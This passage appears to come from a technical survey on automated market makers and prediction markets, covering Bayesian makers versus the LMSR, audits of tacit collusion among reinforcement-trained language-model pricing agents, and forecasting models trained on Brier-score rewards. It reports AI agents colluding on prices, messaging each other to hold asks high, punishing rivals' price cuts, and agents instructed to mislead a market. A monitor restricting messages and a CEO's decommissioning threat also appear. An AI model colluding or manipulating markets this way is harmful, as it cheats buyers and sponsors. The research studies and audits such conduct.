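After many balanced trades, earlier Bayesian market makers became so certain of their estimate that they hardly reacted to important news. Brahma and colleagues therefore made their maker check its last few trades. It calculates how probable those trades are under its current standard deviation and under one twice as large, and doubles its standard deviation if the larger one fits better. A run of purchases, for example, may be more probable under the larger one. Checking fewer trades lets the maker react faster to news, but also makes it more likely to mistake a chance run of purchases for news.

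### Trials against the LMSR

In the first trials, simulated traders received noisy estimates of a value that occasionally jumped. Brahma and colleagues chose *b* = 125 to give the LMSR about the same average spread as the Bayesian maker. On the scale of a contract that pays $1, the Bayesian maker made an average of $20.81 per run and the LMSR lost $24.57. The Bayesian maker's price was typically 2.9 cents from the true value, and the LMSR's was 5.4 cents away. But when each jump could move the value anywhere between $0 and $1, the Bayesian maker's worst loss was $502, compared with $84 for the LMSR.

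Brahma and colleagues also ran six trials with groups of 9 to 17 people, who traded two similar contracts at once, one with each maker. The Bayesian maker earned more in five trials. It made $472 in the first, although about $300 of that came from one person who was willing to pay the maximum price. In the fourth trial it lost $106, four times as much as the LMSR. It had a narrower spread in four of the six trials, all four after Brahma and colleagues lengthened its window from five trades to ten. In the two trials where the true value changed partway through, it adjusted about as fast as the LMSR or faster.

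The third set of trials used ten trading programs. Some received new information about the event in every round, while the rest followed simple rules based on past prices and acted mainly as noise traders. The LMSR had *b* = 150, which limited its loss to $104. Each cell gives the result for the Bayesian maker first and then the LMSR:

| Informed programs | Average profit | Largest loss | Spread in cents | Typical price error in cents |
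|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | −$8 / −$19 | $305 / $74 | 2.38 / 2.35 | 16.1 / 19.3 |
| 4 of 10 | $166 / −$15 | $734 / $104 | 1.24 / 1.94 | 12.2 / 13.0 |
| 6 of 10 | $236 / −$11 | $4,807 / $104 | 1.06 / 1.88 | 10.8 / 14.1 |
| 10 of 10 | −$3 / −$31 | $756 / $97 | 0.94 / 1.95 | 9.3 / 8.4 |

The Bayesian maker earned its large profits when both kinds of program were present, because it could learn from the informed ones and profit from the others. With only informed programs, it roughly broke even and its price was slightly less accurate than the LMSR's.

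Most of these programs did not learn from the price. This puts the LMSR at a disadvantage because its price settles only if traders come to agree. When two of four informed programs also used past prices, the LMSR's typical error in a settled market fell from 6.3 to 4.6 cents, slightly below the Bayesian maker's 4.9. None of the programs trained against the Bayesian maker to find its weaknesses. Brahma and colleagues report that many people tried and failed to manipulate it in a longer-running market on instructor ratings, but a patient learning agent would be a harder test.

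### What the sponsor gives up

A sponsor that replaces the LMSR with a maker that aims to break even gives up the guaranteed limit on its losses. In the worst run of these trials, the Bayesian maker lost $6,895, or 66 times the LMSR's limit. The sponsor can leave this risk to an outside firm that acts as the maker, but the firm will then protect itself by widening its spreads or stopping quoting.

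The sponsor also pays much less for information. With ten informed programs, the LMSR paid them an average of $31 per run, and the Bayesian maker paid them only $3. This saves money if traders already have the information, as these programs did. But someone who has to inspect the bridge before trading needs to earn back the cost, and a break-even maker can only pay her what it wins from noise traders, who may be absent from a market on an obscure question.

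A maker that learns to maximize its profit also creates a problem for the forecast. If it bids 30 cents and asks 70, an engineer who puts the chance at 65% doesn't trade, and the price never reflects her information. Learned prices may also respond badly to trades. When Colliard and colleagues had makers offer the same asset to two clients in a row, the makers raised their average price from 4.8 to 5.8 after the first client bought. The competitive price would have risen from 2.8 to 3.4. The makers hardly lowered their price when the first client didn't buy, although her refusal was evidence that the asset was worthless. In another experiment, makers raised their prices within a few hundred clients when adverse selection increased, but did not lower them when it decreased.

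Researchers have shown these markups and the effects of tick size only in models of ordinary securities, and the size of the markups cannot carry over directly. The average learned price was 4.97, although the asset could pay at most 4. Clients paid it because many had strong private reasons to buy, but few people would pay more than $1 for a contract that pays at most $1. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) also models an ordinary financial market, and studies how a learning maker and a learning trader can drift into lasting overpricing. A prediction market eventually settles at $0 or $1, which limits how long a price can stay wrong.

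Slow settlement also makes it harder to learn from live trading. In the study by Colliard and colleagues, market makers learned the asset's value after every client, a million times per session. A market maker on the bridge contract has to wait months for a single result, so it would have to train in simulations or on contracts that settle much faster.

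## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in pricing and trading games

The Q-learners in the last two sections began with no information about their markets and tried every possible order or price many times. A language model asked for a price mostly gives the few answers that its earlier training made likely, and policy-gradient training can strengthen an answer only if the model tries it. Tran and Yu, whose re-test traced the Q-learning traders' low orders mostly to a learning bias, also trained small language models in two simulated markets. The models learned what was profitable against the rival they trained with, but only if they readily tried it. Some pairs reached the same high prices for different reasons, and the difference became visible only when one of the firms had to cut its price.

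### Two firms that both charge $2

The pricing game is the two-firm game that Calvano and colleagues used. Each product costs its seller $1, and a firm gradually loses customers as its price rises above the other's. The Nash price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93.

Suppose both firms charge $2 and earn about 50% more than they would at the Nash price. As with the Q-learners, these profits do not show whether either firm would punish a price cut. A regulator would need to know this, because a threat of punishment and a bad pricing habit require different remedies.

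Watching the firms for longer may not show whether they punish each other for cutting prices. Sara Fish and two co-authors found that prompted language models kept prices above the competitive level. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they looked for punishment in the models' written plans and in how prices moved during play. But a firm that only maximizes its current profit also lowers its price somewhat after a rival does. Tran and Yu repeated the price analysis with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which they told to consider only the current period. Its prices followed the rival's last price twice as closely as GPT-4's had in the original study, even though the prospect of later punishment could not have affected them.

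### An audit with forced price cuts

Tran and Yu test for enforcement directly, with the kind of forced deviation they used on the Q-learning traders. The copy of the market includes the agents' histories, their notes and all the random draws still to come. In the pricing game, they force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. Since the two versions share their random draws, later differences between them come from the cut. (This works best for models that researchers run themselves. Without any forced cut, the two versions gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls to such models, but in only 23% to 45% of calls to OpenAI's servers, which makes those results noisier.)

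A response of 1 means that the rival matches the first firm's price cut in full, and 0 means that it does not react. A firm that only maximizes current profit would have a response of about 0.4 for most prices in these experiments. Enforcement therefore requires a response larger than 0.4, and the cut must be unprofitable over the next several periods.

The audit also includes placebos, which are agents that cannot collude because they act alone or consider only the current period. If they reach the same outcome as the agents being tested, strategy is not needed to explain it. Another check multiplies every price and cost by ten. This is like changing the currency, so any equilibrium, including a cartel, should stay at the same point between the Nash and monopoly prices. If an agent's price moves relative to those two, the agent is following a rule that depends on the size of the numbers.

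Finally, the audit has to detect agents that are known to punish price cuts. In the pricing game, Q-learners answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, answered with one 1.72 times as large when instructed to punish. The audit detected both, but it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts.

### What each rival taught

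Most of the training used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In each period, the model received a plain description of the market and the results of the last eight periods, and responded with a price. Tran and Yu trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method, on groups of eight sessions of 16 periods each. The method credited each price with the profit from that period and later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period. It used the group's average credit as the baseline, so the model was not updated if all eight sessions earned the same.

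Before training, the model typically charged $8.60 and earned 13% of the Nash profit. Tran and Yu then trained it separately against three kinds of rival.

In self-play, the model learned to add 50 cents to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 47 cents. It used this markup for all but 2 of 8,000 test prices and did not react to a price cut. When all prices and costs were ten times larger, it still added 50 cents, although the Nash markup was $4.73. Its profit fell to about a tenth of the Nash level. A version trained with no weight on future profit learned almost the same markup.

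The next rival played tit-for-tat, copying the model's price from the previous period. When the model cut its price, it gained customers for only one period before the rival matched the cut, so it learned to keep its price high. It never learned to punish price cuts, because this rival never cut first.

The third rival was a program that charged the monopoly price but cheated from the third period on, cutting that price by 10% to 25% about half the time. The model could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant responding with a price at least 10 cents below both the Nash price and the rival's reduced price. Instead, the model learned to match the cuts. This was immediately profitable because the rival usually returned to the monopoly price, which left the model as the cheaper firm.

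After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself, as might happen if competing firms bought the same product. The table shows one run for each rival. The last column is the total effect of the cut on the profit of the firm that made it, as a share of one period's Nash profit:

| Rival in training | Usual price of both copies | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
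|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Models trained against tit-for-tat charged the same price as models trained against the cheater and earned almost the same profit, but only the cheater-trained models made undercutting unprofitable. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, the cheater-trained model matched its rival's price cuts and the other did not respond to cuts, so the audit showed which firm was enforcing the price.

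### How firmly the copies enforced their price

Under the demand formula, when both firms charge $2, each earns 33 cents per potential customer. A firm that cuts to $1.80 while its rival stays at $2 earns 42 cents in that period. If it then returns to $2 while its rival cuts to $1.80, it earns 24 cents. The loss is barely larger than the gain, so the result depends on what the copies do afterwards.

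The copies enforced a high price in four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly. In these four runs, eight periods after one firm cut its price, its rival's price was still lower by at least three-quarters of that cut. In three other runs, the copies alternated each period as the cheaper firm, and the original cut was profitable for the firm that made it. In the remaining two, the copies failed to hold a high price and drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

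Even the four successful pairs deterred only large price cuts. Both firms earn more at $1.93 than at $2. In the pairs Tran and Yu tested with several sizes of cut, a cut of 5% or less was therefore generally profitable even when the rival matched it, while a 20% cut lost money. In most pairs, a 10% cut was also profitable after both firms had been held at $2 for eight periods. The copies also matched price rises in full, so they had learned to copy the last price they saw, and their enforcement was a by-product of that copying.

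With nine runs, the true share of enforcing pairs could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a related training method, produced enforcing pairs in all three of its runs, one of them narrowly. Other models trained against the cheater formed enforcing pairs in three of nine runs. Training against a cheater can therefore produce enforcement, but there are too few runs to estimate precisely how often it would.

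### The price war the models rarely tried

A price war cost 27% of one period's Nash profit, but answering every cheat with one would have earned about 5% more over a session than matching the price. GRPO would also have rewarded price wars, because replacing a single matched price with a war early in a session raised the credit by about one period's Nash profit.

The models rarely responded to a cheat with a war, so training had few chances to reinforce one. Each of the nine runs tried a war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. Model size does not seem to explain this, since four larger untrained Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, tried a war only twice in 31,543 responses. PPO can learn even when all the sessions in a group agree, but its runs also rarely tried a war and learned to match.

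Q-learners, which try prices at random, did find the price war. After three million periods, about 30 times as much experience as the language models had, 49 of 50 used it in at least a tenth of their answers. When Q-learners had about as much experience as the language models, only one in 50 used it at all.

Tran and Yu suggest that matching was easier to find because the prompt included the rival's last price but not the war price. They tested this by adding the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompts of 19 trained models. Sixteen opened at exactly $1.34 in at least 97% of sessions, without any provocation, so seeing the right price had not taught them when to use it.

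### Forcing the war into training

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war, and updated the model as if it had chosen that price itself. By the end of training, the model chose a price war in 30% to 58% of the responses that were not replaced, in all four runs. The rival cheated about 2.4 times per session instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the Nash level. When the forced price wars were left out of the updates, the model did not learn to start price wars.

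Most of these models did not apply the lesson when playing against their own copies. The copies again settled at about $2, a price the cheating program had never charged. In three of the four runs, they responded to a 10% cut only by matching it, so the cut was profitable. Two of these three models did wage a price war after a large cut from the monopoly price, where the cheating program had always started. The third waged one early in a session but not in period 51. The prompt showed the period number, and training sessions had ended after 16 periods.

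In the fourth run, the copies waged the war at $2 as well, and every price cut that Tran and Yu tried lost money. The strategy was also risky for the copies, since in one of their 40 sessions a small early difference between their prices set off a war that ended with both pricing at cost. When wars were forced in only 3% of answers, one run produced copies that fell into such a war in every session.

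A model's record against the rival it trained against is a poor predictor of how it will act against a copy of itself. A different starting price or period number can be enough to change its response.

### Trading by the number shown

The trading experiments used the Kyle market, with the price impact fixed at the value where the market maker breaks even against competing traders. More noise trading lowers that value, so a trader should order more. If the noise doubles, the orders in every equilibrium double.

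In self-play, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order exactly the value in its prompt in two of the three markets where it trained, so a value of 0.60 produced an order for 0.60. On a scale where 0 is the Nash benchmark and 1 is the cartel benchmark, this rule scored 1.18 when the noise was twice as variable as the asset's value, and profits were about as high as a cartel's. When the two were equally variable, it scored −1.62, and the traders earned less than a third of the Nash profit. The model ordered the same amount when it traded alone or trained with no weight on future profit, and it did not react when its rival deviated.

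Prompted models without step-by-step reasoning made a similar mistake. This table shows how much each of two Qwen3-8B traders ordered per unit of value as the noise increased:

| Noise relative to the asset's value | Nash order | Cartel order | Qwen3-8B's order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

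The traders hardly changed their orders, but the benchmarks changed enough that a reader could infer reckless competition from the first row alone or a cartel from the last. Stating the maker's price rule in the prompt barely helped. Another model, Mistral-7B, scored 1.07 at the middle noise level, very close to the cartel benchmark, but lost money.

Reasoning models adjusted to the noise. With either one or two rivals, GPT-5.5 traded at the Nash level and GPT-5.4-nano ordered about half as much as it did alone. With one rival, GPT-5.4-nano's order was close to the cartel order and gave it a score of 1.39, but its rival did not respond to deviations.

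Only two of 140 tests of traders without instructions to punish showed a response significantly above zero, fewer than the 2.8 expected by chance. Most of these tests are weak evidence because the traders saw only the total order flow, and even traders instructed to punish hardly responded in that setting. The 24 tests in which traders saw each other's orders are stronger evidence. None of them showed punishment, although half of those using the most profitable deviation were sensitive enough to detect a response less than a fifth the size of the instructed traders' response.

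As in the pricing game, a model trained against a program that punished large orders learned to trade at about the cartel level to avoid punishment, but copies of the model did not punish each other.

### GPT-5.2 and what the models wrote

Prompted models' prices also depended on the scale of the numbers they saw. When the currency unit changed tenfold, Qwen3-32B's price went from 96% of the way between the Nash and monopoly prices to 25%. Only GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, punished a rival's price cuts without being told to. Tran and Yu ran it at high reasoning effort in eight sessions, using a prompt from Fish and her co-authors that lets each agent keep a file of plans. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 responded with a cut 1.01 times as large, whereas a firm maximizing only its current profit would have made one 0.37 times as large. But only two sessions settled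 at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level.

One firm's plan included the rule "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". To test whether such a rule was enough by itself, Tran and Yu restored one of the two cartel-like sessions with its history and plans, and changed only the sentence stating the goal. When the model was told to maximize its current profit, it followed cuts by 0.40, about as much as that goal requires. This result comes from one session with four forced cuts, but it suggests that the model followed its written rule only when future profit counted.

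The other models' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. Some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their answers but never retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, about four in five messages proposed acting together, excluding those sent when the asset was worth nothing extra. When the traders could see each other's orders, over half of the messages proposed trading more and only a tenth proposed trading less. A cartel in this market has to trade less, so their coordination lost them money.

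Prices also depend on how a developer connects a model to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper firm wins every customer. Prompted models kept prices high when they saw the full price history and set a price every period. When they instead saw summaries and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 periods, prices between copies of a model fell toward the Nash level. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Prices may also depend on how similar the agents are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents bring high prices down, though a difference in model size alone has little effect.

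### Sellers in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, as they do on a prediction market's order book. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the average of their prices. Sellers could usually send one message per round to all the other sellers.

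In the experiment on messages, the agents ran on GPT-4.1, with ten sessions for each condition. Further experiments added oversight, in which another model watched the messages and could restrict them to five characters, or pressure, in which a message from the CEO threatened to decommission sellers with low profit margins:

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
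| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can communicate. Sellers that could exchange messages set higher asking prices, and their prices became more alike. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, also rated their written reasoning as showing more signs of coordination. It gave nearly the same scores when it rated the same rounds again, so its scores are consistent, but not necessarily correct.

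Agrawal and colleagues based their findings on asks, trade prices and profits only on market outcomes, and based the coordination scores on what the sellers wrote. They never forced a seller to undercut the others, so they cannot show that the others would have punished it. The messages are better evidence that the sellers tried to agree. One seller urged the others to "hold firm on higher asks", and after the restriction some sent a single arrow or the word "wait".

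The price benchmark is also doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything higher as a sign of collusion. But the five buyers and five sellers would all trade at any price between $80 and $100, so $90 is only the price that splits the gains from trade evenly. The researchers also drew the opening asks at random between $95 and $100, which may have influenced the sellers.

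If everyone had traded in every round at $90, the sellers would have made $1,500 in total. They made less than half of that in every condition, so they missed most of the possible trades. Sellers who could communicate earned less on average than those who could not. The result under pressure is harder to interpret because the CEO told sellers that management scored them on the average price of their trades. A seller with that goal has a reason to hold out for a high price even if it ignores the other sellers. A placebo with a single seller could have separated the effect of this goal from coordination among sellers.

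Language models also trade poorly where collusion is not the obvious explanation. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers whose valuations differed, so that the competitive outcome was six trades at $2. In the last round, prices deviated from $2 by 12% to 28%, depending on the model, compared with 3.5% among the people in the original experiment. GPT-5.4 agents averaged fewer than four trades per round because they kept improving their offers by a cent without accepting anyone else's. Agrawal and colleagues had suggested that colluding sellers could be using one-cent reductions to signal to each other. Struski and colleagues point out that such behavior is hard to attribute to collusion if the models do not reliably reach competitive prices to begin with.

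### From these games to a subsidized market

None of these experiments included event contracts or a sponsor's subsidy. The models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters, played about 100,000 periods and faced only one rival at a time. Today's strongest models are far more capable, and GPT-5.2's behavior suggests that they may not ignore a price cut.

The pricing results are most relevant to market makers that run copies of the same model. Each can see the other's quotes on the order book, so it could easily learn to copy the last one. But the sellers in the pricing game did not face adverse selection. If one maker on the bridge contract narrows its spread and the other matches it, both may lose money to the engineer, which could teach them to stop matching.

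A sponsor could run the audit before letting such agents collect a subsidy, but it would need access to the agents and a simulated copy of the market, because nobody can duplicate a live exchange and its traders. The sponsor would also have to test more than one starting price and more than one moment in the session, because the models with forced training often punished a price cut in one situation and only matched it in another.

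## Language models paid by a scoring rule

What the models in the last section learned depended on the rivals they met in training. A sponsor who only wants a probability can train a model without rivals by scoring its forecasts against what happened. This makes the forecasts more accurate and better calibrated. But filling a market with copies of that model adds little to a single forecast, because the copies are wrong about the same questions.

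### Training on accuracy

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. They picked a random date while each question was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model replied with a probability *p*, and its reward was

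*R* = −(*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters call this squared error the Brier score, and the reward is strictly proper. A reply without a readable probability earned −1, the worst possible score. The model saw each question only once, since on a second pass it could simply have remembered the outcome. The best version trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and about 100,000 machine-generated ones.

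The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often such events happened:

| Forecaster | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

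Training made a small model forecast better than o1, a leading model at the time, but still much worse than the market. The method also works on larger models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that when the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b with a Brier reward, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. On that scale, always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

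Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every question, choosing the side the model considered underpriced and paying the Polymarket price plus one cent for costs. The bets cost $433 and earned a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. The average share cost 34 cents, and about 38% of the shares paid out. A forecaster less accurate than the market can still profit this way, because a one-share bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price. Almost all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

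These hypothetical profits come from a simulation that assumed a share was always for sale within a cent of the last price, but spreads on real exchanges are often wider. In a similar exercise in *ForecastGym* (2026), four newer models did worse. They bet on their own forecasts, held the shares to settlement, and lost about 4 to 6 cents per dollar staked, although the margin of error was wide enough to include a sizable profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains that even a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money by betting badly, and derives a betting rule that reliably turns accuracy into expected profit.

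### How a proper reward can teach overconfidence

Turtel and colleagues first tried GRPO, the training method from the last section. Standard GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for its group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The model trained this way put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. When the researchers left out the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme.

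Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 68% and 72%. If the event happens, 72% scores better by 0.024. If it doesn't, 68% scores better by 0.056. The first case occurs 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the upward and downward pushes cancel on average and the model stays near 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes both differences the same size. The model is then pushed up more than twice as often as down, by equal amounts, and drifts toward 100%. In effect, the division replaces the squared-error rule with the other rule in the opening section's table, which rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty.

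In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for questions with any number of outcomes. With large groups, the divided reward pulls the model toward probabilities proportional to *q*ₖ/*σ*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the correct probability of outcome *k* given the evidence and *σ*ₖ is the spread of the model's scores when *k* happens. These probabilities are correct only if the spread is the same for every outcome. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

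### What the reward teaches

In this training a forecast can't affect anybody else. The event has already happened, no one trades afterwards, and the model doesn't get a second turn. Like an LMSR trader who trades only once, it has no chance to learn to bluff, wait or punish a rival. It learns to turn evidence into a probability and, if it does its own research, to look for better evidence.

Ye and colleagues measured the two skills separately. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search news archives and forecast Polymarket events at several dates before each one resolved. They then gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to various models, which forecast from them without searching. With the same articles, the trained model's squared error was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Using the articles found by the trained model also reduced every model's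 error, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. (These errors are summed over all possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.) Most of the measured improvement was therefore in reading the evidence rather than finding it.

A Brier reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome, which matters to a sponsor who already has a market price. A forecast of 80% earns the same reward whether the price was 50 cents or already 80. An LMSR would pay only for the improvement, but the best report is the same under both rules, so switching would not by itself teach the model anything different. The model also has to see the price, or it may put its effort into working out information the price already reflects.

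### Ten copies in one market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded in an LMSR with *b* = 100. Each trial had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The agents traded one after another in random order for three rounds. Each began with $100 and carried its gains and losses over to the next question.

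A script made the models' trades. Each model saw the prices, then gave its answer and a confidence *c*. If *c* was above the price *p* of that answer, the script spent a share of the agent's wealth equal to *c* − *p*, up to a maximum of 95%. For example, if the price is 50 cents and an agent with $100 is 95% confident, the script spends $45, which moves the price to 68 cents. An agent maximizing its expected profit at that confidence would spend the whole $100 and move the price to 82 cents. If the next agent is equally confident, the script spends another $27 and moves the price from 68 to 76 cents.

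The market favored the correct answer on 67.6% of the questions, while a single agent answering alone was right on 70.2%. With a margin of error of about 5 points, this doesn't prove that the market was worse, but it clearly didn't help. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Larger markets were no better:

| Agents | Market accuracy | Effective number of forecasters |
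|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The last column comes from a formula for the average of several estimates. Suppose *N* forecasters have errors with the same variance *σ*², and any two of them have errors with correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = *σ*² [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] / *N*

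The average of *M* independent forecasters would have variance *σ*²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*N*ₑ = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Begin and colleagues recorded whether each agent was right or wrong on each question and found an average correlation (*ρ*) of 0.70 between honest agents. Ten agents therefore count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent agents. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand agents would count as about 1.4. The formula describes a simple average, whereas an LMSR gives more weight to agents with more money, so the formula is only a rough guide to the price.

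Most of the correlation arises because the same questions are hard for all the agents, not because the agents could see the price and follow each other. Copies of Llama that answered separately, without a market, still had correlations of about 0.6. Shared difficulty alone can produce a correlation this high. If a model gets half the questions wrong 90% of the time and the other half wrong 10% of the time, two copies that answer independently will have a correlation of 0.64.

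In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that most of the apparent excess agreement between models on academic multiple-choice tests disappeared once they allowed for the difficulty of each question. They add that difficulty is estimated from the models' answers, so errors shared by a similar set of models can be mistaken for difficulty. The cause of the agreement hardly matters to a sponsor deciding whether to add an eleventh copy of a model, because the new copy will probably fail on the same questions as the other ten.

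### Before and after preference training

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they then show it pairs of answers and train it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Begin and colleagues compared models saved just before and just after this step. Each figure for correlation is between copies of the same model:

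| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Each pair differs only by the DPO step, so this is good evidence that DPO raised the correlation in these models. The Princeton result is the least informative, because a model that is nearly guessing has weakly correlated errors anyway. The effect may not hold for every model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the variety of a model's answers falls most during DPO in some model families and during the earlier imitation stage in others.

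A higher correlation between copies means that the model answers more consistently, which is not necessarily bad. Ten copies of the larger Tulu model counted as 1.9 forecasters before DPO and 1.3 afterwards, but each copy was right 10 percentage points more often, so a sponsor might well prefer the copies trained with DPO. Making answers more random lowers the correlation without adding information. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21 and accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

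### Mixing model families

Different models may know different things. Begin and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4 models of similar size. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters would count as about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues did not report whether mixing models made a market more accurate. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as a skeptic or a domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy.

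TruthfulQA questions have known answers, and many models have absorbed the same misconceptions. Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who both correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither has made a mistake.

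*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether combining models improves the forecast. It compares every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team took two forecasts from Mantic's trained gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced accuracy most, although it was only the third most accurate model, because its forecasts differed more from the others'. The trained model was the second hardest to replace. Training on outcomes had made it about as accurate as the leading models, but its forecasts still differed from theirs.

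A few well-chosen models may be enough. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divided 70 forecasters into 16 groups and found that in 11 of them, some pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help.

### Agents told to mislead

Begin and colleagues also told some agents to identify the correct answer and bet against it. With five honest and five misleading agents, the market's accuracy fell to 59.2%, and with one honest and nine misleading agents it was 59.6%. Agents that debated instead of trading were more accurate than the market when nine of ten were honest (74.0%) but much less accurate when only one was (44.0%).

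In another version, the misleading agents skipped a bet whenever the correct answer already cost more than 65 cents. They skipped about 45% of their bets, and accuracy rose sharply:

| Honest and misleading agents | Always betting | Skipping costly bets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 55.2% | 77.2% |
| 1 and 9 | 58.4% | 75.2% |

A script, rather than the models, canceled bets after looking up the price of the correct answer. Begin and colleagues describe these agents as deterring themselves, because an LMSR makes it expensive to overturn a confident price. Each agent could afford this, though, since it started with $100 and moving the wrong answer from 35 to 50 cents costs about $26.

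The script's access to the correct answer probably also explains how these markets beat a single honest agent. An agent that tries to mislead the market but is mistaken about which answer is correct ends up betting on the correct one. The script lets such bets through while the price is wrong, and stops harmful bets once the price is right.

Begin and colleagues themselves call the result an upper bound, for a different reason. Their agents usually stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, regardless of how often they were right, so the script placed large bets for the honest agents. Those bets quickly pushed the price past the point where the misleading agents stopped. Better-calibrated agents would bet less, so the misleading ones would stop less often.

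### Honest reports and new information

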